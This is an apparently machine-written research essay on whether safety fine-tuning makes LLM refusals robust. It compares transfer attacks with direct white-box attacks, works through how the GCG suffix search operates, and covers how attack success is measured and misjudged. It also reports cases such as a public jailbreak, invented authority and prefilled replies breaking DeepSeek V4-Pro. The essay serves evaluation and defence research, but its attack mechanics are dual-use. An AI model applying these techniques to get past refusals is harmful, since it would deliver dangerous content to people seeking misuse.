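# Does safety fine-tuning make refusal robust? Transfer attacks and white-box attacks on the fine-tuned model

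## Refusal training, the ways it is attacked and how success is measured

Companies that build chat assistants train their language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this work that changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. The original model is the model before fine-tuning, and the edited model is the model after it. Some users try to get harmful answers anyway by rewording a request or adding text to it, and researchers do the same to test how well the training works. They can reuse prompts that worked on another model, often the original one (a transfer attack), or search for new prompts that work on the edited model itself (a direct attack). The two tests often give different results, so it is unclear whether the training has made refusal robust or has only stopped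 the old prompts from working.

Llama-2-7B-Chat is a small open model that Meta released in 2023. Meta made it by training Llama-2-7B, which only continues text, to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, sent it unsafe requests from five benchmarks and got no harmful answers. They then added strings of odd-looking text that a computer search had found using two other open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, but the strings had no measurable effect. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, had run the same kind of search on Llama-2-7B-Chat itself, and a single string from that search obtained harmful answers to 84% of 100 requests not used in the search.

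The model is now old and small, but several groups have attacked it, so their results can be compared, and they are not fully consistent. When Meade and colleagues searched for attack strings directly on the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, the strings raised the rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average. (The 2025 journal version of their paper is retitled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.) Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models, but a good part comes from how the two teams searched and what they counted as a success.

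### Two kinds of refusal training

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests paired with the answers the model should give, including refusals of harmful requests, and adjusts the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) Meade and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B this way on Saferpaca, a dataset that adds a few hundred safety examples to an ordinary collection of instructions. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 2.1% of plain requests, averaged over the same five benchmarks.

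In preference training, someone marks which of two answers is better, and the training shifts the model towards that answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model to predict these choices and then updates the language model to score well on it. Meta used RLHF for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and updates the language model's weights directly to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. A developer can also use adversarial fine-tuning, which means generating attacks during training and training the model to resist them.

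Two models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 2.1% and 0% of the time, a difference that a user asking plainly would hardly notice. The difference was large when Meade and colleagues searched directly for attack strings, which took fewer steps to find and worked more often against the supervised models.

### What the attacker has to work with

An attacker with the least access can only send prompts prepared in advance, without changing them. This is enough access to run a static test, which uses a public list of known jailbreaks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalizes how prompts are built and then applied. An attack method uses some model $L_0$ to construct its prompts, and the tester then applies those prompts to a target $L$. The attack is direct if $L_0 = L$ and a transfer attack otherwise.

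An attacker who can also read the replies and try again can improve the prompts. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses a second language model to rewrite the request after each failure. Best-of-N is a cruder method that tries thousands of versions of the request, each with a few characters scrambled at random, and keeps the most harmful answer. But refusals look much alike, so an attacker who sees only text learns little from an attempt that almost worked.

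Some services return the probability the model gave to each token along with the reply, and attackers can use these probabilities to improve a prompt. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) ran a random search over the tokens of a prompt suffix, guided by the probability that the reply starts with "Sure". They began with 25 tokens because longer suffixes were harder to optimise, and at 60 tokens the model often answered an unrelated request instead.

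An attacker with the full weights can read or alter the model's internal states and compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if any part of the input changed slightly. In an embedding-space attack, the attacker changes the numerical vectors that the model converts its input into, and the altered vectors may not correspond to any text.

Knowing how the edited model was produced gives an attacker a further advantage. Fine-tuning moves the weights in small steps, $\theta_0 \to \theta_1 \to \dots \to \theta_C$, from the original model to the edited one. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, saved intermediate versions and attacked them in order, starting each search from the string that had worked on the version before. They tested defences against prompt injection, where an instruction hidden in a document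 hijacks the model, and counted an attack as a success if the reply began with the word "Hacked". The success rate rose from near zero to as much as 100% against StruQ, a supervised defence, and to as much as 96% against SecAlign, which uses DPO. Ordinary attackers do not have the intermediate versions, but someone with the original and edited weights can approximate them by interpolating between the two. The percentages should not be applied to refusal, which is a different problem, but the mechanism probably carries over. A search that starts from scratch on the final model may fail simply because it starts too far from any solution.

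This ladder ranks attacks by access, which is what the attacker can see. The severity of a test also depends on whether the attack is adaptive, meaning that somebody has designed or tuned it for the particular defence being tested. A tester may have the weights and still not adapt the attack to the defence, so the ladder does not rank tests by severity.

A white-box attack can fail on a model that other attacks would break. The standard white-box attack searches for a prompt that makes the reply begin "Sure, here's" followed by the request. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports the probability that a range of models assigned to that opening when given a harmless request, for a blog post about a software library. Several models with special safety training found it extremely improbable, likely because their training data contained answers in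 just that format. The standard attack on such a model therefore targets a phrase the model has learned to avoid even when the request is harmless, and its failure is little evidence about whether the model would comply in different words. The paper also points to R2D2, a model trained against one white-box attack, which resisted other attacks with the same target phrase fairly well but remained vulnerable to PAIR, which needs only queries. A white-box search can also fail because the defence has made the gradients useless, even though working attacks still exist (gradient masking). To interpret a failed white-box attack, a reader therefore needs to know how hard the attackers tried as well as what access they had.

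### How GCG finds a suffix

The white-box attack in most of these experiments is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that the search can change. The suffix is usually 20 tokens long and usually starts as a row of exclamation marks.

The search needs a number to push down. Zou and colleagues do not specify the whole harmful answer, since many different answers would do. They specify only its opening, an affirmative sentence that repeats the request. If the prompt with its suffix is $x_{1:n}$ and the target opening is the $H$ tokens $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$, the loss is

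$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(x^{\star}_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n},\,x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1}).$$

The loss is low when the model is likely to begin with the target, and the bet is that a model which has begun that way will carry on. Repeating the request matters. A target of "Sure" alone would reward a suffix that tells the model to forget the question and tell a joke. (Supervised refusal training minimises the same kind of expression, with a refusal as the target. There the prompt stays fixed and the weights change, and in GCG it is the other way round.)

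Tokens are discrete, so one cannot nudge a suffix slightly in a good direction. One has to swap a token for another, and with 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Llama 2, there are about 640,000 possible single swaps. Trying them all at every step would cost far too much. GCG uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist. It writes the token at position $i$ as a vector $e_{x_i}$ with one entry per vocabulary item, a one for the token that is there and zeros elsewhere, and computes

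$$\nabla_{e_{x_i}}\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) \in \mathbb{R}^{|V|}.$$

Each entry estimates how the loss would change if the corresponding token were placed at position $i$. For each position, GCG keeps the 256 tokens with the most negative entries, which leaves 20 × 256 = 5,120 candidate swaps.

These estimates are linear approximations, which are accurate only for small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large change. GCG therefore picks 512 of the candidates at random, builds the 512 suffixes that each differ from the current one in a single token, and runs the model on all of them to compute the true loss. The greedy step then replaces the current suffix with the one that has the lowest loss. As Zou and colleagues write the algorithm, it makes this swap even if all 512 are worse than the current suffix. GCG then computes new gradients and repeats the process, normally for 500 steps. This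 takes 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes for each harmful request, which is a large part of why so many evaluations use few requests.

To get one suffix that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues sum the losses and gradients over several requests, adding each new one only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. Their 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat came from a suffix trained this way on 25 requests. AutoPrompt, an older method that differs mainly in choosing in advance which position to change at each step, scored 35% on the same test.

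### Deciding what counts as a success

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. Write $f$ for the model, $s$ for the suffix, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the requests and $J$ for whatever judges the reply, giving 1 for harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(f(x_i \,\Vert\, s),\,x_i\big).$$

A high ASR may not be caused by the suffix. Vicuna-7B gave harmful answers to 35% of the requests in one of the benchmarks that Meade and colleagues used, even with no suffix attached. They therefore report the change in ASR, $\Delta\mathrm{ASR} = \mathrm{ASR}(s) - \mathrm{ASR}(\varnothing)$, which is the rate with the suffix minus the rate without it, and set negative values to zero. The transfer gap is the ASR of a direct attack on the edited model minus the ASR of a transfer attack on it. For Llama-2-7B-Chat,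 the reported figures are 84% for a direct attack and 0% for a transfer attack, but they aren't directly comparable because the teams that reported them used different requests and, more importantly, different versions of $J$.

The early version of $J$ was a list of phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reproduces the list that Zou and colleagues introduced, which has about thirty entries such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI", "illegal" and "OpenAI". An attack counts as a success if the reply contains none of them. Gibberish or a polite change of subject can therefore count as a success, while a full set of instructions counts as a failure if it mentions that the activity is illegal.

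*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored the same GCG attacks with the phrase list and with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as judge. The ASR was about 30 points lower with GPT-4o, falling from 93.3% to 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 68.7% to 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B. The phrase list didn't work on GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, because the usual apologies rarely appeared. With GPT-4o as judge, the ASR on that model was 4.0%. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline across the three models to size. I would be cautious about that interpretation, since the models come from three developers with different safety training, and the search tried only 100 candidates a step for 200 steps, about 8% of the usual budget.

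Model judges read the reply, but they also make errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several with human majority votes on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three general-purpose chat models mostly raised fewer false alarms, but caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies.

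Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for what this does to a result. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge flags a share TPR of the harmful replies and a share FPR of the harmless ones, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, an attack works half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's mistakes are more often false alarms on one model and more often misses on the other. Measuring the change in ASR when the suffix is added only partly corrects for this. If the judge's error rates are the same with and without the suffix, the false alarms cancel and the measured change is the true change multiplied by TPR − FPR. But a nonsense suffix can produce strange replies, and safety fine-tuning can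 change how a model words its answers, so the error rates may well change too. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges on more than five million replies and found that the difference between the judges' ASRs varied by attack and by model, up to 25 points for some attacks. It varied even among four models descended from Mistral 7B.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the harshest audit so far, collected 6,642 human labels on replies from four attacked models and found that common judges performed close to chance. The sample has many hard cases because it includes only replies that one judge had already flagged as harmful, so the finding does not apply to ordinary refusals. It does apply to the replies that are counted as successful attacks. Only 1,437 of the 6,642 labels were "harmful", according to the paper's counts (its printed percentages are reversed).

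### Few requests, many attempts

Safety benchmarks commonly hold between 100 and 500 requests, and researchers often use only a subset. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 58%. A transfer gap is the difference between two rates, so it carries the noise of both. With 100 requests in each test and rates near one half, a gap of ten points could be due to chance, unless the tester compares the results request by request. Meade and colleagues tested their transferred strings on 25 requests, and no successes in 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The contrast on Llama-2-7B-Chat is too large for this noise to explain, and Beyer and colleagues concede that a small dataset is enough when the effect is big.

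Sampling noise and judge error can also combine. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests, using numbers read off a chart. The automated judge rated about 88% of o1's responses and 79% of Claude's as safe, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Under human judgment, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was not significant (p ≈ 0.38).

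Mistakes in an attack's code can also make a model look more robust than it is, without triggering an error message. Any claim that a direct attack failed therefore depends on the code being correct. For example, Llama-2-7B-Chat begins every reply with an invisible whitespace token. GCG reached an ASR of 91% after 250 steps when Beyer and colleagues accounted for this token, but only 63% when they left it out. On the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sensible choices of prompt template, token filter and numerical precision moved the ASR between 71% and 85%, and dropping the system prompt lowered it to 47%.

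Measured success also depends on the number of attempts. If a prompt has a chance $p$ of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to a published comparison in which GCG scored 31% on Llama-2-13B-Chat and a rival method scored 89%. GCG was scored on one reply per request and the rival on the best of 392. With 392 replies, a request with a 1% chance per reply succeeds 98% of the time. The same researchers also sent Llama-2-7B-Chat 160 plain requests, with no attack, 50 times each at a setting that makes replies very random, and obtained an ASR of 83%. Some of those requests were barely harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), so the figure overstates how well repeated sampling works. Still, the same model gave no harmful answers in a test by Meade and colleagues, who took a single reply, built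 from the most probable token at each step.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) argues that judging a model by such single replies overstates its robustness, because real users draw random replies in enormous numbers. Adding repeated sampling to existing attacks raised the ASR by up to 37 points with the same amount of computing, and it could change which of two models ranked as safer. More replies also give the judge more chances to be wrong. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand will produce about ten false alarms in the 10,000 tries that Best-of-N may make on one request. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks before correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

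The number of tries affects the transfer gap in particular, because transfer and white-box attacks seldom get the same number. A replayed suffix typically gets one, while the 91% on Llama-2-7B-Chat counts a request as broken if the suffix at any of 250 steps produced a harmful reply. Part of the gap between two such figures would remain even if the white-box search had found nothing specific to the edited model. Giving the transfer attack 250 different suffixes as well would show how much.

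## The view that transfer and fixed-prompt tests measure what matters

Many published safety scores come from sending every model the same list of harmful requests and counting how often each one refuses. The requests are sometimes wrapped in jailbreaks that worked on other models, but no attack is designed for the model being tested. Defenders of this practice think it is the right way to judge safety fine-tuning because it comes close to how people misuse chatbots.

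People who hold this view argue that someone using a closed model through an app or an API (the interface through which programs send it requests) never sees its weights or gradients, so they cannot run GCG on it, but they can paste in a prompt from the internet. They conclude that if fine-tuning has made such prompts useless, misuse has become harder, even if a search using the weights could still find prompts that work.

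This rules out only white-box attacks. A user without gradients can still attack the model directly by rewording a request until something works. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in breaking AI models, includes a tally of 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 contestants on 26 models. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, and 1,179 of the contestants, roughly a quarter, succeeded at least once. For the other three quarters, the realistic route is a jailbreak that somebody else has published.

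Defenders of transfer tests also say that most real misuse relies on published jailbreaks. The contest figures are indirect evidence for this claim. They suggest that inventing a jailbreak is hard for most people, but they do not show how often people who intend harm copy one.

### The same prompts for every model

A white-box score depends on the attacker as well as the model, as with the overlooked whitespace token on Llama-2-7B-Chat. A fixed-prompt test gives every model the same text and involves no search that an evaluator could get wrong. It is also easy to repeat when a new model comes out. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) evaluated 24 models on five public benchmarks, including 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page now has replies from 81 models to the same 400 requests.

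Shared requests make comparisons more precise as well. Let $A$ and $B$ be the judged results of two models on one request. Over $n$ requests, the difference between their average scores has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar A-\bar B)=\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{n}.$$

If both models tend to fail on the same requests, the covariance is positive and the difference is less noisy than with two separate lists.

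Requests differ greatly in how reliably a model refuses them. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models, which could use tools inside a sandbox with no network connection. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test, the models complied in about 15% of runs on average, from 3.6% for the most cautious to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. If the MiniMax model had the same 44.2% chance of complying in every run, it would have complied at least once in five runs with 95% of the requests. It did so with only 68.3%, so it must refuse some requests far more reliably than others. Two testers who chose different requests could easily reach different verdicts on it.

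Arena's requests also have the advantage that real users wrote them. Researchers wrote most lists, and these become less useful over time. The AIMS page labels *HarmBench* "saturated", meaning that most models now score too well for the list to separate them. (The replies there come from asking each question plainly, while the original benchmark applied 16 attack methods to the questions.) Old jailbreaks also become less useful. JailbreakBench stores prompts from earlier PAIR and GCG searches, and *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes it as one of several suites that fix the threat model, the requests and the scoring in advance. When the cloud company Ubicloud compared four current models, three of them refused 96% to 99% of HarmBench requests and resisted all of the stored jailbreaks.

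DeepSeek V4 Pro still fell well behind in the same comparison. It averaged 78.9 over Ubicloud's five tests, against 93.6 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from the chip maker NVIDIA. An overused list of prompts can therefore show that a model is well behind the leaders, even though it can't rank the leaders themselves.

To keep its test from becoming outdated, Gray Swan takes new attacks from its contests and keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. It has compared 54 models this way on requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 1.4% of chemical and 2.9% of biological attempts, while those on Google's Gemini 4 Neon succeeded in 5.7% and 6.2%.

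### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

*Toward a safer future* (2026) announces a Safety Index covering 56 models, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026. The index combines the firm's versions of four public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with a fifth that the firm wrote, AA-Safety-Adversarial. The fifth test checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques, and the firm plans to add more sophisticated ones later. The index therefore measures resistance to techniques that many people already know.

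A lot of work can go into a fixed prompt. For *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) had experts write 500 adversarial prompts about threats to national security and public safety. Each prompt has its own rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions, which leaves the judge less room for interpretation than a general instruction to spot harm. Scale AI, the company behind the test, has written more than 1,010 such prompts and keeps about half of them out of the public dataset.

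A model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal rate, so the index also measures how often a model answers harmless requests of the same kind. OR-Bench tests for over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. The final score is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on the refusal rate. White-box papers often report only the ASR, which doesn't show whether a model has learned to recognise harm or just to refuse requests in general.

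The firm restricts the index to harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as offensive hacking, child abuse material and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgment. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) had similarly argued in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that researchers should test against clear product safety specifications before abstract ethical principles.

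The way Artificial Analysis tests models complicates any conclusion about fine-tuning. It tests closed models through their makers' own APIs and runs open models locally without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and replies. It chose this setup because a motivated attacker would encounter the models in these forms. The user gets no harmful answer whether the API blocks a request before the model answers or the model itself refuses, but only the model's refusal is evidence about its weights. The launch article therefore treats API blocks and model refusals as separate questions. A closed model's high score may be due in good part to filters that the open models were tested without.

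Developers already use these fixed tests to judge safety fine-tuning. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) reports on further training of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small NVIDIA model. Scale began with supervised fine-tuning on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts, then added synthetic tasks and DPO. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, its FORTRESS risk score (lower is better) fell from 25.8 to 20.8 after the supervised stage and to 15.3 by the end. Its refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones rose from 8.0% to 12.5%, all after the supervised stage. With reasoning switched off, the risk score fell from 56.4 to 38.1.

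Five hundred prompts are enough to rule out chance as the explanation for a ten-point fall. The fixed test also showed, without a gradient search, which stage of training made the model more prone to needless refusals and how much its safety depended on reasoning. But the fall may partly reflect the model learning to recognise one team's style of prompt, since Scale's Red Team built the training prompts and also helped create FORTRESS. Scale also sells this kind of training. Jailbreaks written by people unconnected to Scale would be a better test.

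### A published jailbreak that still worked

Such a check can expose a serious weakness. In *Security Stress Test*, a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which trailed in Ubicloud's comparison. They sent it requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism through DeepSeek's official API. The model blocked every harmful request when they asked plainly. They then tried an unchanged jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked every time.

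The team also tried two other attacks. In one, the attacker pretends to have special authorisation, and in the other, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Attacker's time | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for V3.2, unmodified | User prompt | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| Invented authority | User prompt, system message | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
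| Prefilled reply | User prompt, system message, start of the reply | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The old prompt was the quickest to use, needed the least access and worked at least as well as the others. No direct attack could have beaten it, so the transfer gap on these requests cannot be above zero. The jailbroken model's answers were also useful, because it kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

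How hard the attackers tried matters a great deal when an attack fails, but it has no bearing on this result. The post gives neither the number of requests nor the method of judging replies, but a success rate of 99.6% implies at least about 220 attempts, and a judge would have to be wrong about nearly all of them to overturn the finding. Small tests can be just as decisive. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, on 50 common jailbreak prompts, and all 50 succeeded. That puts the true success rate for such prompts above 94%, with 95% confidence.

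The V4-Pro result is weaker evidence about any particular round of fine-tuning, because V3.2 was the previous product and not necessarily the original model from which DeepSeek made V4-Pro's final version. Struppek and colleagues conclude only that DeepSeek's updates to its safeguards, if there were any, failed to deal with a publicly known jailbreak.

The test also shows that a score on a fixed list of prompts can mislead, because it depends on which prompts are included. V4-Pro would have scored perfectly on a list of plain requests and zero on a list that included this one jailbreak.

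### What a failed transfer leaves open

A transfer attack that succeeds proves a weakness, because the harmful answer is there to read. One that fails may only have been the wrong attack. Suppose a model has a weakness that some practical attack could exploit, and that a given transfer test would expose it with probability $c$. A robust model always passes. By Bayes' rule, a pass changes the odds that the model is weak as follows:

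$$\text{odds after a pass} = (1-c)\times\text{odds before}.$$

A pass cuts the odds to a tenth of what they were if $c$ is 0.9, but hardly changes them if $c$ is 0.1. Testers seldom know $c$, and it probably falls as a list gets older and developers train against that list. A transfer result gives only a lower bound on what the best attack could do. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for instance, resisted the transferred strings but not a direct search.

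Some benchmark makers acknowledge the limits of their tests. MLCommons, an industry consortium that grades chat models, writes that its tests "only have negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result is informative but a good one shows only that the testers found no critical weakness. MLCommons also states in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* that experts invented the prompts and that the test does not cover long conversations.

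Defenders of transfer tests can accept all of this and reply that a bound on ordinary misuse is still useful. If a tester draws 300 prompts at random from the attacks that ordinary users try, and all of them fail, then the success rate for attacks of that kind is below about 1% with 95% confidence. That number is useful to the public and to businesses choosing a chatbot for their customers. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point criticizes the fact that leaderboards compare models' abilities within hours of release, while developers measure safety in private, against standards they set themselves. Testers can also estimate the cost of breaking a model, as FAR.AI does in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), but it is far easier to start with a shared list of prompts.

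The reply holds only to the extent that the sampled prompts represent real misuse, and neither source is a random sample of it. Arena's requests come from real conversations, but more from people asking directly than from people reusing jailbreaks. Gray Swan's attacks come from contestants who know they are in a contest. The bound can also become outdated quickly, because one skilled person can find a new jailbreak and post it, after which using it counts as ordinary misuse. The provider of a closed model can then add the prompt to its tests and change the model or its filters. DeepSeek can do that on its own API, but it cannot patch the copies of V4-Pro that other people have already downloaded.

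## The view that only attacks on the fine-tuned model itself measure robustness

Security researchers judge a defence by how well it withstands attackers who know about it. By that standard, replaying old suffixes on a fine-tuned model shows little about its robustness, because they were found by attacking a different model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) set out this standard for image classifiers, and Nicholas Carlini later co-wrote the GCG paper.

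Their case rests partly on how rare failures can be. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. But attackers search for inputs that fail, so a tester who wants to know what they will find has to search too, on the same model.

### Why a transfer result is only a lower bound

Fix a set $S$ of suffixes that the attacker may use, for example every string of 20 tokens. Write $\mathrm{ASR}_E(s)$ for the success rate of suffix $s$ on the edited model, and let $s_O$ be the suffix that works best on the original model. Since $s_O$ is a member of $S$,

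$$\mathrm{ASR}_E(s_O)\;\le\;\max_{s\in S}\mathrm{ASR}_E(s).$$

The two sides of the inequality are equal only if no other suffix does better on the edited model. The inequality doesn't limit the gap between them, so a transfer attack that scores 5% is compatible with a worst case anywhere from 5% to 100%.

An attacker may also use a different suffix for each request. With $f_E$ for the edited model and $J$ for the judge as before, the worst-case ASR is then

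$$V_E=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{s\in S}J\big(f_E(x_i\,\Vert\,s),\,x_i\big),$$

which is at least as large as the rate for any single suffix. (This assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt and that the judge makes no mistakes.)

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, made the same argument for image classifiers. They noted that the average error on a random test sample may be too high or too low, but approaches the true value as the sample grows. The error under a particular attack is biased low as an estimate of the worst-case error, because the attack may miss some of the model's weaknesses. Testing 10,000 requests instead of 100 would therefore give a more precise estimate of how well that attack works, but would not narrow the gap between that estimate and the worst case. Uesato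 and colleagues call this gap the model's obscurity to the attack.

A direct attack has the same limitation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, and a normal GCG run tries 256,000 of them. The best suffix it finds is only one member of $S$, so the attack's ASR is also a lower bound, and a poor search can make it very low. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, found that fine-tuning made image classifiers more robust to a white-box attack, but their attack took a single step along the gradient. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on that attack alone, since many defences stop it almost perfectly and its inventors never meant it as a strong test.

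Because both results are lower bounds, the higher one is more informative. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting each request as broken if any attack broke it. They include transfer attacks for this reason, and also as a check on the white-box search. If transfer attacks succeed more often than the white-box search, the search has probably gone wrong, perhaps because of gradient masking.

People can still dispute the choice of $S$. If $S$ is only a public list of jailbreaks, a tester who tries every prompt on it has computed the maximum exactly. We can't determine mathematically which attackers matter, but a test on a small set shouldn't be reported as measuring robustness to a larger one.

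### A worked example

In an invented example, a tester runs a suffix search on the original model for 100 harmful requests and gets it to comply with 60 of them. The developer then fine-tunes the model. The tester replays the 60 successful suffixes on the fine-tuned model, each with its original request, and 5 still work. The tester then runs a new search on the fine-tuned model, with the same number of steps and the same judge, and gets it to comply with 45 requests.

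The apparent improvement is 60 − 5 = 55 points. The improvement against an attacker who searches again is 60 − 45 = 15 points. The transfer gap is 45 − 5 = 40 points, and it accounts for the whole difference:

$$\underbrace{60-5}_{\text{apparent}}=\underbrace{(60-45)}_{\text{real}}+\underbrace{(45-5)}_{\text{transfer gap}}.$$

A developer who tested only by replaying the old suffixes would report that fine-tuning cut successful attacks by 92%. With a fresh search, the cut is 25%. The replay's 55-point drop in attack success rate is real for an attacker who has only the old suffixes, but nearly three quarters of it disappears once the attacker repeats the search.

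The 15-point improvement is also uncertain. If the two sets of results were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 to 29 points. More fundamentally, 60 and 45 are both lower bounds, so the difference between them is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true improvement. Fine-tuning may have made suffixes harder to find without removing many of them, in which case a longer search would shrink the improvement further. The 15 points therefore apply only to this search at this budget. The 5 replayed successes may also include requests that the new search missed, and counting those would raise the fine-tuned model's score from 45 to as much as 50.

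### Attackers who do not know about the defence

The distrust of transfer tests comes from a series of failed defences for image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps, without the shortlists of candidate tokens that GCG uses.

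The high-level representation guided denoiser, a defence for image classifiers, used a second neural network to clean each image before the classifier saw it. It won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks by people who did not know which defence they faced. In what its designers called a white-box test, they prepared attacks on the classifier alone and replayed them on the classifier with the denoiser, just as one might replay an original model's suffixes on the edited model. When Uesato and colleagues repeated this test, the defended classifier still labelled 75% of the altered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they treated the denoiser and classifier as one network and followed the gradient through both, changing no pixel by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

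Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, got the same 0% accuracy with an unmodified standard attack. They could also make the classifier give any label they chose, every time. The other defence they tested, Pixel Deflection, swaps random pixels for their neighbours and then smooths the picture. The swapping step has no usable gradient, so they substituted an approximate one, and accuracy again fell to 0%.

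The denoiser's designers said openly that they had tested it against an "oblivious" attacker, the accepted term for one who is unaware of the defence. Athalye and Carlini concluded that security against such an attacker "is not useful". Carlini had helped to define the category a year earlier, but only as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defences failed even against that. Athalye and Carlini argue that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. They add that this also holds for black-box attackers, who may not know the defence's exact parameters but can still know that it exists.

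This last point counters part of the case for transfer tests. A user of a closed chatbot has no access to its gradients but knows that the company trained it to refuse. However, the image results do not show how large the gap is for refusal. Searching over text is harder than searching over pixels, so an attacker may find fewer of the attacks that exist.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Researchers took the criticism seriously. In 2017 almost nobody who proposed an image defence tested it with adaptive attacks, but by 2020 nearly everybody did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen of the newer defences from leading conferences, chosen to cover different ideas, and reduced the accuracy of each substantially below its published level. Almost all thirteen had already passed an adaptive test by their own designers.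 *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) took a similar approach to defences for language models.

Mixup Inference, one of the thirteen, blends each image with other images chosen at random before classifying it. Tramèr and colleagues compared four accuracies on attacked images:

| Classifier | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | Standard | 42.5% |
| With the defence | Unaware of the defence | 63.4% |
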